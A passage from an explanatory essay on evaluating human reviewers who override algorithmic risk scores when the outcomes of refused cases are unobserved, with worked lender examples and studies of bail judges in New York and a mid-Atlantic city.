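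At the breakdown value, the difference disappears only if hidden facts push the two groups' errors in opposite directions. An analyst who thinks hidden facts work in much the same way in both groups could add that as an assumption, which would either raise the breakdown value or leave it unchanged. Whether 1.69 is already large is a matter of judgement, since the data contain no default rate for unfunded applicants.

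The finding also depends on the measure. The AUC was slightly higher for poorer applicants, at 0.616 against 0.603, and at ρ₂ = 1.25 the two ranges were almost identical (0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653). The score therefore ranked people about equally well in both groups. Mean squared error also depends on a group's default rate, so a higher error for one group doesn't necessarily mean that the score ranks its members less well. The abstract of the November 2025 revision still reports that the assumptions substantially affect both risk predictions and fairness comparisons.

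### A second outcome that everyone has

The bank study varied the limit on the gap without deriving it from other evidence. One source of such evidence is random assignment of cases to strict and lenient reviewers, which the next section covers. Another is a proxy, a related outcome that the analyst can also observe for refused applicants.

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses credit reports to study rejected mortgage applicants. Someone refused a mortgage may still have a car loan, and their credit report shows whether they defaulted on it. Among approved applicants, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage. Using this measure, Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well, measured by AUC, for minority or low-income applicants.

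Rambachan and colleagues show how to turn a proxy into bounds. They assume that it matches the true outcome equally often for refused and approved applicants with the same record. Let γ be that share and q the share of refused applicants with a bad proxy outcome. The refused applicants' true failure rate, r, then satisfies

|1 − γ − q| ≤ r ≤ 1 − |γ − q|

Suppose the imaginary lender obtains credit reports for the 400 people refused against advice and finds that 40% of them defaulted on another debt. Among approved applicants, the two outcomes match 90% of the time. If they also match for 90% of the refused, the two failure rates can't differ by more than 10 points, so r lies between 30% and 50%. Between 120 and 200 of the 400 would then have failed, and V is between +20 and +180, so the lender could conclude that its overrides help.

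That conclusion fails if the match rate among refused applicants is 87.5% or lower, and the lender can check the rate only among approved applicants. The refusal could also change the match. Someone who wanted the loan to pay off a credit card may default on the card because the lender refused the loan, even though they would have repaid it. People with no other debt have no proxy outcome.

In medicine, the proxy is often what happens to the patient later. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. An untested patient has no test result, but hospital and death records show whether the patient later had serious heart trouble or died. They found that doctors tested many patients who had a low predicted risk and gained nothing from the test. Doctors also left untested some patients with a high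 predicted risk, who went on to suffer serious harm, including death.

This is strong evidence that doctors did not have good unrecorded reasons to think those patients were safe. But a later death can have another cause, and a doctor may rightly skip the test for a patient too frail for the treatment that would follow. If a patient's heart attack was never recorded, the decision not to test would wrongly appear correct.

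### A known overall rate

Sometimes an outside source gives the outcome rate for everyone, such as a national figure for how common a disease is. If the lender knew the failure rate P that its 7,000 recommended applicants would have had with no refusals, it could solve for the missing number directly:

b = 7,000P − 1,320, and so V = 14,000P − 2,860

The overrides help if P is above 20.43%. Approved applicants fail at 20%, so the sign of V depends on a difference of less than half a percentage point, and an error of one point in P changes V by 140. When reviewers refuse few people, even a large gap barely changes the overall rate, so P has to be extremely accurate. P would be a much better guide to the gap if reviewers refused half the applicants.

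The figure also has to describe the right group. Suppose the lender knows only that 28% of all 10,000 applicants would have failed. Then b + c = 2,800 − 1,530 = 1,270. Since c can make up the difference, b can still take any value from 0 to 400, and the interval for V remains −220 to +580.

*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) assumes that the disease rate is known and that doctors test the riskiest patients first, departing from that order only because of a limited set of recorded features. These two constraints improved the estimates in theory and in simulated data. In a study of breast cancer, the model's estimated risks also predicted later diagnoses. Its estimates are more precise than bounds on the gap alone would be, but they depend on the chosen form of the model as well as on the disease rate. A national rate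 may be wrong for the patients in the data, for instance if they volunteered for a health study and are healthier than average.

### Cases on which experts agree

Some applicants look so risky that every officer refuses them. Matching can't help with them because no similar applicants were approved. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga et al., 2021) uses the experts' shared decision in such cases to help train an algorithm, and relies on observed outcomes elsewhere. Usually only one expert has seen each case, so the method estimates from similar cases whether others would have agreed. In clinical simulations and child-welfare data, models trained this way predicted better than models trained on outcomes or decisions alone.

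Suppose 50 of the lender's 400 refused applicants have a kind of record that every officer refuses. If we assume that all 50 would have defaulted, and apply the usual 20% default rate to the other 350, then b = 50 + 70 = 120 and V = +20. If the 50 would also have defaulted at 20%, V is −60, so the whole difference comes from assuming that the officers were right about them.

The approach treats reviewers as right wherever they agree, so it is better suited to training an algorithm than to judging overrides. Reviewers can also agree because they share a prejudice or follow the same bad rule. Suppose the log recorded recent moves to town, and officers refused all 900 newcomers. The method would then count all 900 as people who would have defaulted, when only 90 would have.

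## What does random assignment of cases to reviewers add?

Loan officers differ in how many people they turn down. If the lender assigns applications at random, a strict officer and a lenient one receive the same mix of applicants, apart from chance differences, including the same share with unrecorded problems. The lenient officer approves some applicants the strict officer would have refused, so the lender can see whether they repay. The lender doesn't have to guess how strongly unrecorded facts affect decisions, because random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded facts across officers.

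### Bounds from a lenient officer

Let P be the share of the 7,000 recommended applicants who would fail if the lender approved them all. Officer z approves a share e_z of the applicants in their pile, and a share m_z of those loans fail. For this officer's pile, Manski's no-assumption bounds are

e_z·m_z ≤ P ≤ e_z·m_z + (1 − e_z)

P is the same for every officer, so it must lie within every officer's bounds. The final range therefore runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. Economists call these instrumental-variable bounds, with the officer's identity as the instrument. Manski and Nagin used the same logic when they compared court districts in Utah, although nobody had randomly assigned the young offenders to districts.

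Suppose one officer refuses only 2% of recommended applicants, and 21% of the loans this officer approves fail. Then P is at least 0.98 × 0.21 = 20.58% and at most 22.58%. Since b = 7,000P − 1,320, between 121 and 261 of the 400 refused applicants would have failed, and

+21 ≤ V ≤ +301

The overrides helped. With no assumption, the range was −220 to +580, a width of 800. A single lenient officer reduces the width to 280, which is twice the product of the 7,000 applicants and the officer's 2% refusal rate. The officer's record also distinguishes the two lenders whose logs looked identical. At the lender where officers phoned employers, b was 175, which is inside the range. At the lender where they distrusted newcomers, b was 51 and P was 19.6%, so an officer who approved 98% of a random pile could not have seen more than 20% of the loans fail.

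Studies that use random assignment often assume that reviewers rank cases alike, so that a lenient officer would approve everyone a stricter one approves. These bounds don't need that assumption. Suppose another officer refuses 3%, and 19.2% of this officer's loans fail. The upper bound on P falls to 18.6% + 3% = 21.6%, and V is at most +167. This officer is stricter than the first but gives a tighter upper bound, because an officer's upper bound exceeds P by the share of the pile who were good borrowers refused a loan. The first officer must therefore have refused good borrowers whom the stricter one would have approved, so a method that assumed a common ranking would be invalid here.

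The bounds on P also limit the possible failure rate among the people each strict officer refused. Suppose an officer refuses 10% of applicants and 19.5% of the approved loans fail. Those failed loans make up 17.55% of the officer's pile, so the refused applicants must account for the rest of P. Using the first officer's range for P, between 30% and 50% of their loans would have failed. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses bounds that follow from random assignment to test individual New York judges.

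### How many cases does it take?

These calculations treat the lenient officer's figures as exact. If the officer has handled 1,000 recommended applications, the lower bound on P has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Each point changes V by 140, so the lower bound on V has a margin of error of about 350, which brings zero back into the range. A 95% interval would cover −220 to +580, so the officer's record would add nothing to the no-assumption bounds.

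The lower bound on P, 20.58%, is only 0.15 percentage points above the break-even rate of 20.43%. If the proportions in the log stayed the same, the lender would need about 270,000 cases from officers like this one before a 95% interval for V excluded zero. Random assignment removes the bias from hidden facts, but the lender still needs a very precise estimate of P unless its reviewers do much better or much worse than the algorithm.

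### Contraction

In their 2017 paper on selective labels, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to compare an algorithm with strict reviewers using only outcomes that somebody observed. They called it contraction. It works as follows:

1. Take the cases that the most lenient reviewer approved.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Refuse the riskiest until the total refusal rate equals that of a stricter reviewer.
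4. Compare the failures that remain with the stricter reviewer's failures.

Suppose the lenient officer and the officer who refuses 10% each handle 1,000 applications. The lenient officer approves 980, of which 206 fail, and the strict officer approves 900, of which 176 fail. To match the strict officer's 900 approvals, the algorithm refuses the 80 riskiest loans that the lenient officer approved. If 40 of those 80 failed, 166 failures remain, 10 fewer than under the strict officer. This comparison uses only the outcomes of approved loans, so we don't have to guess how refused applicants would have done.

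However, the result depends on both the lenient officer, who chose the first 20 refusals, and the algorithm, which chose the other 80. An officer who is unusually good at spotting fraud would therefore make the algorithm look better than it is. Contraction also can't score an algorithm that approves more people than the most lenient reviewer does. It compares two ways of choosing whom else to refuse, whereas V compares the officers' refusals with making those loans instead.

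### Bail judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the working paper behind the 2018 bail study mentioned earlier, applied contraction to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decided whether to release 758,027 defendants before trial. Under state law, they are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will come back to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates. The judges had a recommendation from a six-item checklist but never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the study compares judges with a hypothetical replacement and doesn't measure the value of overriding the algorithm.

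In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, though judges aren't formally drawn by lot. The researchers compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. They sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer.

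If stricter judges simply had a lower tolerance for risk, they would first detain the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their additional detentions among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group, and the rest were people with lower predicted risk. The table compares the stricter judges with contraction.

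| Judges, compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants detained | Fall in missed court dates | Fall if the algorithm had chosen as many people | Extra detention the algorithm needs to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the lenient judges had already used hidden facts to screen out the worst risks, which would have made the algorithm's job easier. They trained a second model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. If those judges were unusually good at reading hidden facts, the defendants they released would be safer than people with the same record released by other judges, and the model would predict too few missed court dates for the other judges' defendants.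 Instead, its predictions were about right at every level of risk.

That is good evidence against a special talent among lenient judges, though two errors could offset each other. Stricter judges detain more people, and if they used hidden facts well, the defendants they released would be safer than the model predicts. A second test used judges whose release rates varied between courthouses or periods. After adjusting for recorded risk, a release rate 10 points higher was associated with a change of only 0.1 points in missed court dates (margin of error about 0.2 points).

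### A worst case for the hidden facts

Contraction only adds detentions. An algorithm that took over the whole decision would also release some defendants whom judges now detain, and nobody knows how those defendants would behave. Kleinberg and colleagues first assumed they would behave like released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by 42% without more missed court dates.

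They then asked how much of this gain depends on the borrowed outcomes. Random assignment helps because, at each level of predicted risk, the lenient judges' release rate shows what share of defendants a lenient judge would have let go. The researchers kept the borrowed rate, ŷ, for that share. For the others, whom even lenient judges detain, they raised the risk to

min(1, αŷ)

With α = 1, hidden facts make no difference. As α grows without limit, every defendant whom a lenient judge detains would have missed court. This limit gives the same average risk as the upper bound on P derived above, calculated separately at each level of recorded risk.

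Even then, missed court dates fall by about 14% instead of 24.7%, which keeps 58.3% of the gain. Detention falls by about 19% instead of 42%, which keeps 44.2%. The result holds because most of the gain comes from detaining people whom judges released, and their outcomes are in the data. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those they released missed court.

The worst case is much more informative here than it was for the lender with its 400 refusals. The New York judges made so many visible errors among the people they released that no assumption about the people they detained can offset them all. This doesn't show whether judges who had seen this algorithm's advice would have overridden it well.

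### Real overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did see an algorithm's advice. The unnamed city used a points-based risk score to recommend release or detention. Their sample covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. They define misconduct as missing court or being rearrested before the case ends.

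To compare judges with the algorithm at equal release rates, the researchers needed the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate. At any release rate, the algorithm releases everyone with a score below some cut-off, so its misconduct rate is the average risk in that group. This is P for that group, which changes with the cut-off. For each cut-off, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate in the group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, then fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

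For defendants recommended for release, the line reached 13.8% misconduct, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs and joined the results into a curve showing the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each release rate. They then compared each judge with the point on the curve at that judge's own release rate.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15%. After allowing for sampling noise, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. These figures come from their 2023 working paper, and they report the same split in the version published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

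The working paper also reports that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. That figure is much less reliable, because its standard error is 14 points and it falls to 20% if only missed court dates count as misconduct. The share doing worse than the algorithm remains at 76% under that definition.

The 2.4 points measure how well judges rank defendants, which isn't quite V, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of V if both kinds of error are weighted equally. Judges released 3,142 people against advice, and about 29% of them misbehaved, so these overrides produced a net gain of about 1,300 correct decisions. Judges also detained 3,784 people against advice. If P is 13.8%, only about 350 of them would have misbehaved, so these overrides produced a net loss of about 3,100. V is then about −1,800, and the uncertainty in P gives it a margin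 of error of roughly 1,000. Without an assumption about how many of the detained would have misbehaved, V could have been anything from about −2,500 to +5,100.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The high-skill group is loosely defined, since it includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%. As a group, the high-skill judges still lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

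High-skill and low-skill judges used the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. No input's effect on release decisions differed significantly between the two groups at the 5% level. The researchers then modeled each group's decisions from those inputs alone and simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. The two models produced nearly the same misconduct rate. High-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

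So the difference comes from whatever moved judges away from their usual response to the recorded inputs, whether useful facts or noise. The researchers sorted judges by performance, which would produce part of this finding anyway, because lucky judges would also beat a model of themselves. But luck wouldn't persist, and among judges with enough cases, one who did a percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half (standard error 0.27).

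Each judge received a report with details that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address. Low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges, although such an address barely predicted misconduct. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges also became stricter with unrelated defendants, and their release rate was 5.6 points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges barely changed, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.064).

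Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation didn't reliably predict which judges were high-skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Much of this information was private only in that the algorithm didn't use it. Judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing began, so the court had many of the facts on file. A better algorithm might use some of them, as with the Allegheny County hotline. But the facts in the report explain only a little of the difference between the groups. The model of low-skill judges' decisions could account for 0.7 points of their 3.5-point shortfall without these facts and 1.0 points with them.

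### Extending the line or bounding the rest

The lender could also extrapolate along a line. Its lenient officer approves 98% with 21% failing, and its strict officer approves 90% with 19.5% failing. Extending the line through these two points to full approval gives a failure rate of 21.4%, so b = 176 and V = +133, compared with bounds on V of +21 to +301 from the lenient officer alone. This single figure depends on assuming that about 40% of the people the lenient officer refused would have failed, but the officer's own record is consistent with any share from none to all.

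That assumption matters more when the gap is longer. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then assuming the remaining defendants behave as well or as badly as possible. In another version, they used a local line, which gives more weight to the judges closest to full release.

| Treatment of the missing outcomes | Share of judges who do worse than the algorithm |
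|---|---|
| Any value for every detained defendant, ignoring random assignment | 0% to 98% |
| Line to the most lenient judge, then any value | 87% to 90% |
| Straight line to full release | 90% |
| Local line to full release | 98% |

The second row is the most persuasive. Its bounds are narrow because at least one judge released everybody at the lower risk scores, which left almost nothing to bound. The lender has no officer that lenient, and many organisations won't either. Even in this study the release rates are estimates, and the highest of 62 noisy estimates will tend to overstate that judge's leniency.

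The straight line's estimate of 13.8% also oddly implies that about 9% of the people whom judges detained against advice would have misbehaved, compared with 14% of those they released on advice. Yet those detained averaged 13 prior arrests, against 7 for the others, and were far more often on probation or parole. The judges' hidden information would have to point strongly in the wrong direction. The local line is even harder to believe because it implies a rate below 1%.

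Sampling error may explain much of this. The standard error is 0.8 points for the whole group but nearly 7 points for the people detained, so they could plausibly have been riskier than the people released. But V reaches zero only if a third of them would have misbehaved, which is more than three standard errors away, so the direction of the finding looks more reliable than its size.

Angelova and colleagues chose extrapolation partly because it allows judges to differ in skill. If all judges ranked defendants alike and reasonably well, those who released more people would see more misconduct. In this city, judges who released more people didn't see more misconduct, and judges with similar release rates had very different results. Extrapolation can still work despite that variation, as long as the average relationship continues up to full release. Bounds don't require the relationship to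 have any particular shape, but how narrow they are depends on the most lenient reviewers.

### When the reviewer changes the outcome

Neither method works unless cases are assigned to reviewers at random. If a bank sends its hardest applications to its most senior officers, an analyst can learn little from their failure rates about other officers' applications. Random assignment within a shift or branch is enough, provided the analyst only compares officers in the same shift or branch. Angelova and colleagues adjusted for shift and time, and found that the judges' cases were then balanced on every recorded characteristic. That makes balance on unrecorded characteristics more plausible but doesn't prove it.

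The bounds sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. Suppose an officer refuses 3% of applicants and 17% of the approved loans fail. This officer's upper bound on P is 19.5%, below the 20.58% minimum implied by the lenient officer's loans. If sampling error can't explain the contradiction, either the two officers' piles of applications differed or the officers affected repayment.

That second possibility matters because both methods also assume that a reviewer affects outcomes only through the decision to approve or refuse. Bail judges also set conditions of release. In the mid-Atlantic city, high-skill judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to require money bail. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that money bail doesn't change behaviour after release,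 but that evidence doesn't cover supervision or treatment. If those conditions work, some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from helping defendants rather than from judging risk.

The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose the lenient officer phones borrowers before each payment is due, and this lowers the failure rate on the officer's loans from 22% to 21%. Without the calls, P would have been at least 21.56%, and V at least +158 instead of +21. The calls would therefore lead the lender to credit the officer's colleagues with too few correct refusals.

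## Can a log prove that a reviewer erred, whatever the reviewer knew?

The methods so far put bounds on the missing outcomes and then estimate what overrides are worth. Rambachan uses the same kind of bounds to test whether a reviewer's decisions could be justified by any private information combined with any of a wide range of preferences. If no such combination could justify them, the reviewer has made what Rambachan calls a systematic prediction mistake.

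### A reviewer who makes the best of the facts

Rambachan starts with a model of a reviewer who decides as well as possible given the record and some private information. The reviewer works out the chance that the case would fail if approved and picks the decision with the lower expected loss. The analyst splits the record into two parts, x₀ and x₁. Features in x₀ may affect how much the reviewer minds each kind of error. For example, a judge might be more reluctant to jail young defendants. Features in x₁ and the private information may affect only the reviewer's estimate of the risk.

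Suppose a bad approval costs 1 and a mistaken refusal costs w, as before. A reviewer who puts the chance of failure at p should approve if p is at most w(1 − p), which means

p ≤ t, where t = w/(1 + w)

With equal weights, the threshold t is 50%. The analyst doesn't know t, which can differ for each value of x₀. The reviewer's beliefs must be accurate, meaning that 30% of the cases the reviewer rates at 30% would fail. The private information is unrestricted and could be worthless or reveal every outcome in advance.

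Now take people who are alike in x₀ and group them by x₁. Let m(x₀, x₁) be the failure rate among approved members of a group, and r̄(x₀, x₁) the highest failure rate that the analyst's bounds allow for its refused members. Rambachan proves that some threshold and some private information can justify the decisions if and only if, for every x₀,

max m(x₀, x₁) ≤ min r̄(x₀, x₁)

where the maximum covers every group with approvals and the minimum every group with refusals. In other words, no approved group may fail more often than the highest rate possible for any refused group.

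### Released at 45%, jailed at 35%

Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have often missed court before, and 45% of them miss court again. The judge also jails some defendants with cleaner records, and the analyst's bounds imply that at most 35% of them would have missed court if released. The two groups are alike in every feature that may affect the judge's preferences.

If the judge follows the model, every released defendant had a risk of at most t, so the group's average risk is also at most t. Since 45% of them missed court, t is at least 45%. Every jailed defendant had a risk of at least t, and the average risk in that group is 35%, so t is at most 35%. No threshold satisfies both conditions. Releasing the first group makes sense only if a needless detention is at least 0.82 times as bad as a missed court date, and jailing the second makes sense only if it is at most 0.54 times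 as bad.

A private reason to trust the defendants who went free would not justify the judge's decisions, because 45% of those defendants failed even after the judge had used any such reasons to choose them. Good private information would have lowered that figure and raised the figure for the jailed.

The judge could have done better even without private information. Swapping the judge's decisions about 100 randomly chosen people from each group would have replaced 45 missed court dates with at most 35, while releasing the same number of people.

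The decisions would be defensible if up to 50% of the jailed group could have missed court. For example, an informant might tell the judge only "release" or "jail" in each case. If half the people marked "jail" would have missed court, a judge with a threshold between 45% and 50% would be right to follow this advice. Rambachan's proof constructs private information of this kind whenever the inequality holds.

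A difference between two released groups would not prove that the judge erred. If 45% of one group and 10% of the other miss court, the judge may be releasing everyone below 50% risk and seeing few borderline cases in the safer group. The analyst also has to test each reviewer separately, because pooled records can break the rule even when each reviewer is consistent. This would happen if a lenient judge released people at 45% risk and a strict judge jailed people at 35% risk.

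### When any decision can be justified

The log alone can't prove a mistake of this kind. If the missing outcomes may take any value, r̄ is 100% for every group, because the judge may have known that every jailed defendant would miss court, and the inequality always holds. The analyst needs bounds from outside the log, such as from random assignment of cases or an assumed limit on how much riskier jailed defendants are than released ones.

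Bounds on outcomes alone can't prove that the judge erred if every recorded feature may affect the judge's preferences. The judge could have a threshold of 50% for the first group and 30% for the second, and both decisions would be correct. If we assume that the features distinguishing the groups don't affect preferences, the judge must apply the same threshold to both, so any difference in treatment has to come from estimates of risk.

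This second part of the impossibility result holds only if the refused members of each group could have been at least as risky as the approved members. The officers who distrusted newcomers approved applicants who failed at a rate of 20% and refused applicants with the same record who would have failed at a rate of 12.75%. If the lender had bounds tight enough to show that the refused group's rate was below 20%, the officers would not pass the test even with a separate threshold for every record.

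*Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) studies an analyst with even less data, who sees only how often a judge grants bail. If the analyst can assume any preferences and beliefs for the judge, any release rate is consistent with rational choice, because the judge may have been indifferent between release and jail. Even when the preferences are fixed, the same release rate is consistent with a wide range of risk levels. Suppose a judge jails defendants whose risk exceeds 30%, and releases 70% of defendants. The average risk could be anywhere from 0% to 30% among the released and from 30% to 100% among the jailed, so the average for all defendants could be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

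Rambachan suggests three ways to decide which features may affect preferences. An analyst can follow earlier research, rely on laws or social norms about what ought to matter, or repeat the test with different sets of features. If the analyst relies on norms, a judge who ignores them can fail the test even while predicting risk perfectly.

### What the mistakes cost

The size of a violation gives a lower limit on how much the mistakes cost, by the reviewer's own standards. Rambachan lets each decision in group x fall short of the best one by an expected cost of up to ε(x), and finds the smallest allowances that make the decisions consistent. With P(x) as the share of cases in group x, the problem is to minimise

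Σ P(x)·ε(x)

subject to ε(x) ≥ 0 and, for every pair of groups x and x′ with the same x₀,

m(x) − r̄(x′) ≤ ε(x) + ε(x′)

The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. The losses from the two kinds of error are scaled to add up to 1.

In the example, the allowances for the two groups must add up to at least 0.10, the gap between 45% and 35%. Suppose the riskier group makes up 10% of the judge's cases and the safer group 30%. The average allowance per case is smallest when the riskier group gets all of it, which gives 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The implied threshold is then 35%, so a missed court date counts as a loss of 0.65. The judge's mistakes are therefore at least as bad as additional missed court dates in about 1.5% of all cases (0.01/0.65).

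A related calculation finds the smallest share of cases the analyst would have to set aside to make the rest consistent. Here it is 10%, the size of the riskier group. The calculation sets aside whole groups, including the correct decisions in them, so this result doesn't mean that 10% of the judge's decisions were wrong.

### Reacting too little to risk

Rambachan also drops the requirement that beliefs be accurate, to see which wrong beliefs would explain the decisions. A judge who underestimates the risk in one group behaves like an accurate judge with a higher threshold for that group. By the same reasoning as before, this effective threshold, τ, lies between the failure rate of the group's released members and the highest possible failure rate for its jailed members.

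If the judge's preferences are the same for a high-risk group H and a low-risk group L, any difference between the effective thresholds must come from beliefs. The ratio

[(1 − τ_H)/τ_H] ÷ [(1 − τ_L)/τ_L]

equals the difference in risk that the judge perceives, divided by the true difference, with both measured as ratios of odds. A value below 1 means that the judge reacts too little to the difference between the groups.

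In the example, τ_H is at least 45% and τ_L at most 35%, so the ratio is at most 0.66. If the true odds of missing court were six times as high in the riskier group, the judge would be acting as if they were at most about four times as high.

The method can't show which group's risk the judge misjudges. In one of Rambachan's examples, the two groups' true risks are 80% and 20%. The ratio is one quarter whether the judge believes they are 67% and 33% or 75% and 43%.

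### Twenty-five judges in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the New York City bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report the full results in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. After exclusions, the data contained 569,256 cases. The researchers tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000 and together heard 243,118. These judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 14.6% of those released missed court.

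The main practical problem was that few defendants had the same record. Even with every feature reduced to a yes or no, there were 134,062 different records, with about four cases each. The researchers therefore trained a model on defendants released by other judges to predict missed court dates, then sorted cases into ten groups by predicted risk. Grouping cases this way can hide mistakes within a group, but it can't make a consistent judge look inconsistent, apart from sampling error.

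The researchers put bounds on the risk of jailed defendants by using the decisions of more lenient judges who heard comparable cases. They then compared the defendants each judge released from the riskier half with those the same judge jailed from the safer half.

| Features that may affect preferences | Judges who fail at the 5% level | After correcting for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
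| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age (over 25 or not) | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The main result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the third row. It means five of the 25 busiest judges, not 20% of all 265 in the data, and it is a lower limit with 95% confidence. Rambachan reports the same 20% in the 2024 version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the abstract describes the outcome as misconduct risk. The detailed figures here come from the 2022 working paper and the report with Ludwig.

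Each row uses a different set of risk groups, and a finer grouping can reveal mistakes that a coarser one misses. This may explain why the last row looks odd, since letting more features affect preferences should by itself make decisions easier to justify.

For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest violation involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest tenths. Most of these violations involved Black defendants. Wherever the data were informative, they showed judges reacting too little to the difference in risk between the safest and riskiest tenths. When the researchers looked only at the middle six tenths, every judge passed.

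That doesn't show that judges handle ordinary cases well. The test compares risky people who went free with safe people who went to jail, and in the middle groups the difference in risk is small. A judge could make many mistakes there without breaking the rule.

Rambachan and Ludwig's estimates of the harm from judges' mistakes are harder to take at face value. Among judges who failed before the correction, the median judge's decisions would be consistent only if 31% of cases were set aside, allowing preferences to vary by race and age. For this judge, the mistakes were as bad as a rise of 9.9 percentage points in missed court dates among released defendants. That figure converts the harm from all the mistakes, including needless detentions, into missed court dates. It can't be a forecast of what better predictions would achieve, since only 14.6% of released defendants missed court. Sampling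 noise probably inflates the figure too, because the researchers calculated it only for judges with apparent violations.

### Automating the extremes

Rambachan next estimated the effect of replacing the judges who had failed the test with an algorithm, measuring outcomes by a weighted total of missed court dates and needless detentions. Because the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing, Rambachan compared the lowest plausible total under the algorithm with the lowest under the judge.

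Replacing these judges only in the two safest and two riskiest tenths did at least as well as the judges at every weight the study considered, and up to 20% better at some.

Full automation did better than the judges at most weights. But if a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, it brought no improvement or made the worst case worse, by up to 25%. In the same range, the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did. Rambachan takes this as a sign that the judges' preferences were close to the assumed ones there, so losing their private information outweighed the gain from correcting their mistakes. Automating the decisions of judges who had passed the test could also make the worst case worse.

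This supports limiting a reviewer's discretion where there is evidence of mistakes and leaving it alone elsewhere. However, the study bounds the two policies separately, not the difference between them, so the 20% isn't a guaranteed gain. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' study, the algorithm hypothetically replaces the judges' decisions rather than giving them advice they could override. New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that the results may not apply to later decisions.

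### A failed test without a prediction mistake

A judge who fails the test either misjudged risk or has preferences that the analyst ruled out. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe it as a joint test of both assumptions. They note that the assumption about preferences could fail if a judge learns in the courtroom that a defendant has a family, which the data don't record, and is more reluctant to jail that person.

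Suppose this judge accepts a 60% risk for parents of young children and a 30% risk for everyone else. Most of the defendants released at 45% might be parents, and most of those jailed at 35% might not be. The judge would then fail the test despite estimating every risk correctly. This explanation works only if parents are more likely to miss court than other defendants with similar records. If they were less likely to, leniency towards them would lower the failure rate of the released group.

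Preferences based on recorded features are easier to handle, because the analyst can add those features to x₀ and repeat the test. The New York study did this for race, age and felony charges, but never for all three at once. A judge who was more reluctant to jail women, or who drew finer distinctions in the seriousness of charges, could still fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

An analyst can't add features that nobody recorded. *Deterrence Effects*, a study of judges who choose which defendants to supervise, also finds that a model must rule out arbitrary unrecorded costs before it can imply anything about judges' choices. Even with those costs ruled out, if judges may have any private information, the study's model implies only that the defendants a judge supervises benefit more from supervision, on average, than those the judge doesn't.

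Choosing the wrong outcome can have the same effect. A judge who worries mainly about violence might release people who often miss court and jail people who rarely miss it but seem dangerous. Missed court dates are a reasonable outcome to use given New York's bail law, but judges may also have cared about crime. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a rearrest as failure, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. When they treated missed court dates, non-violent rearrests and violent rearrests as separate outcomes, at least 20% did. Some judges therefore fail under more than one definition of the outcome, but how many fail clearly depends on the definition.

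### Passing is not evidence of skill

A reviewer can pass because the bounds are loose, the groups are broad or there are too few cases. For the imaginary lender, the highest failure rate in an approved group is 35%, among the 600 applicants whom officers approved against advice. With no assumption about missing outcomes, the officers pass automatically. Given the lenient officer's record from the previous section, the failure rate among the 400 applicants refused against advice could be as high as 65%, which is above 35%, so the officers pass again.

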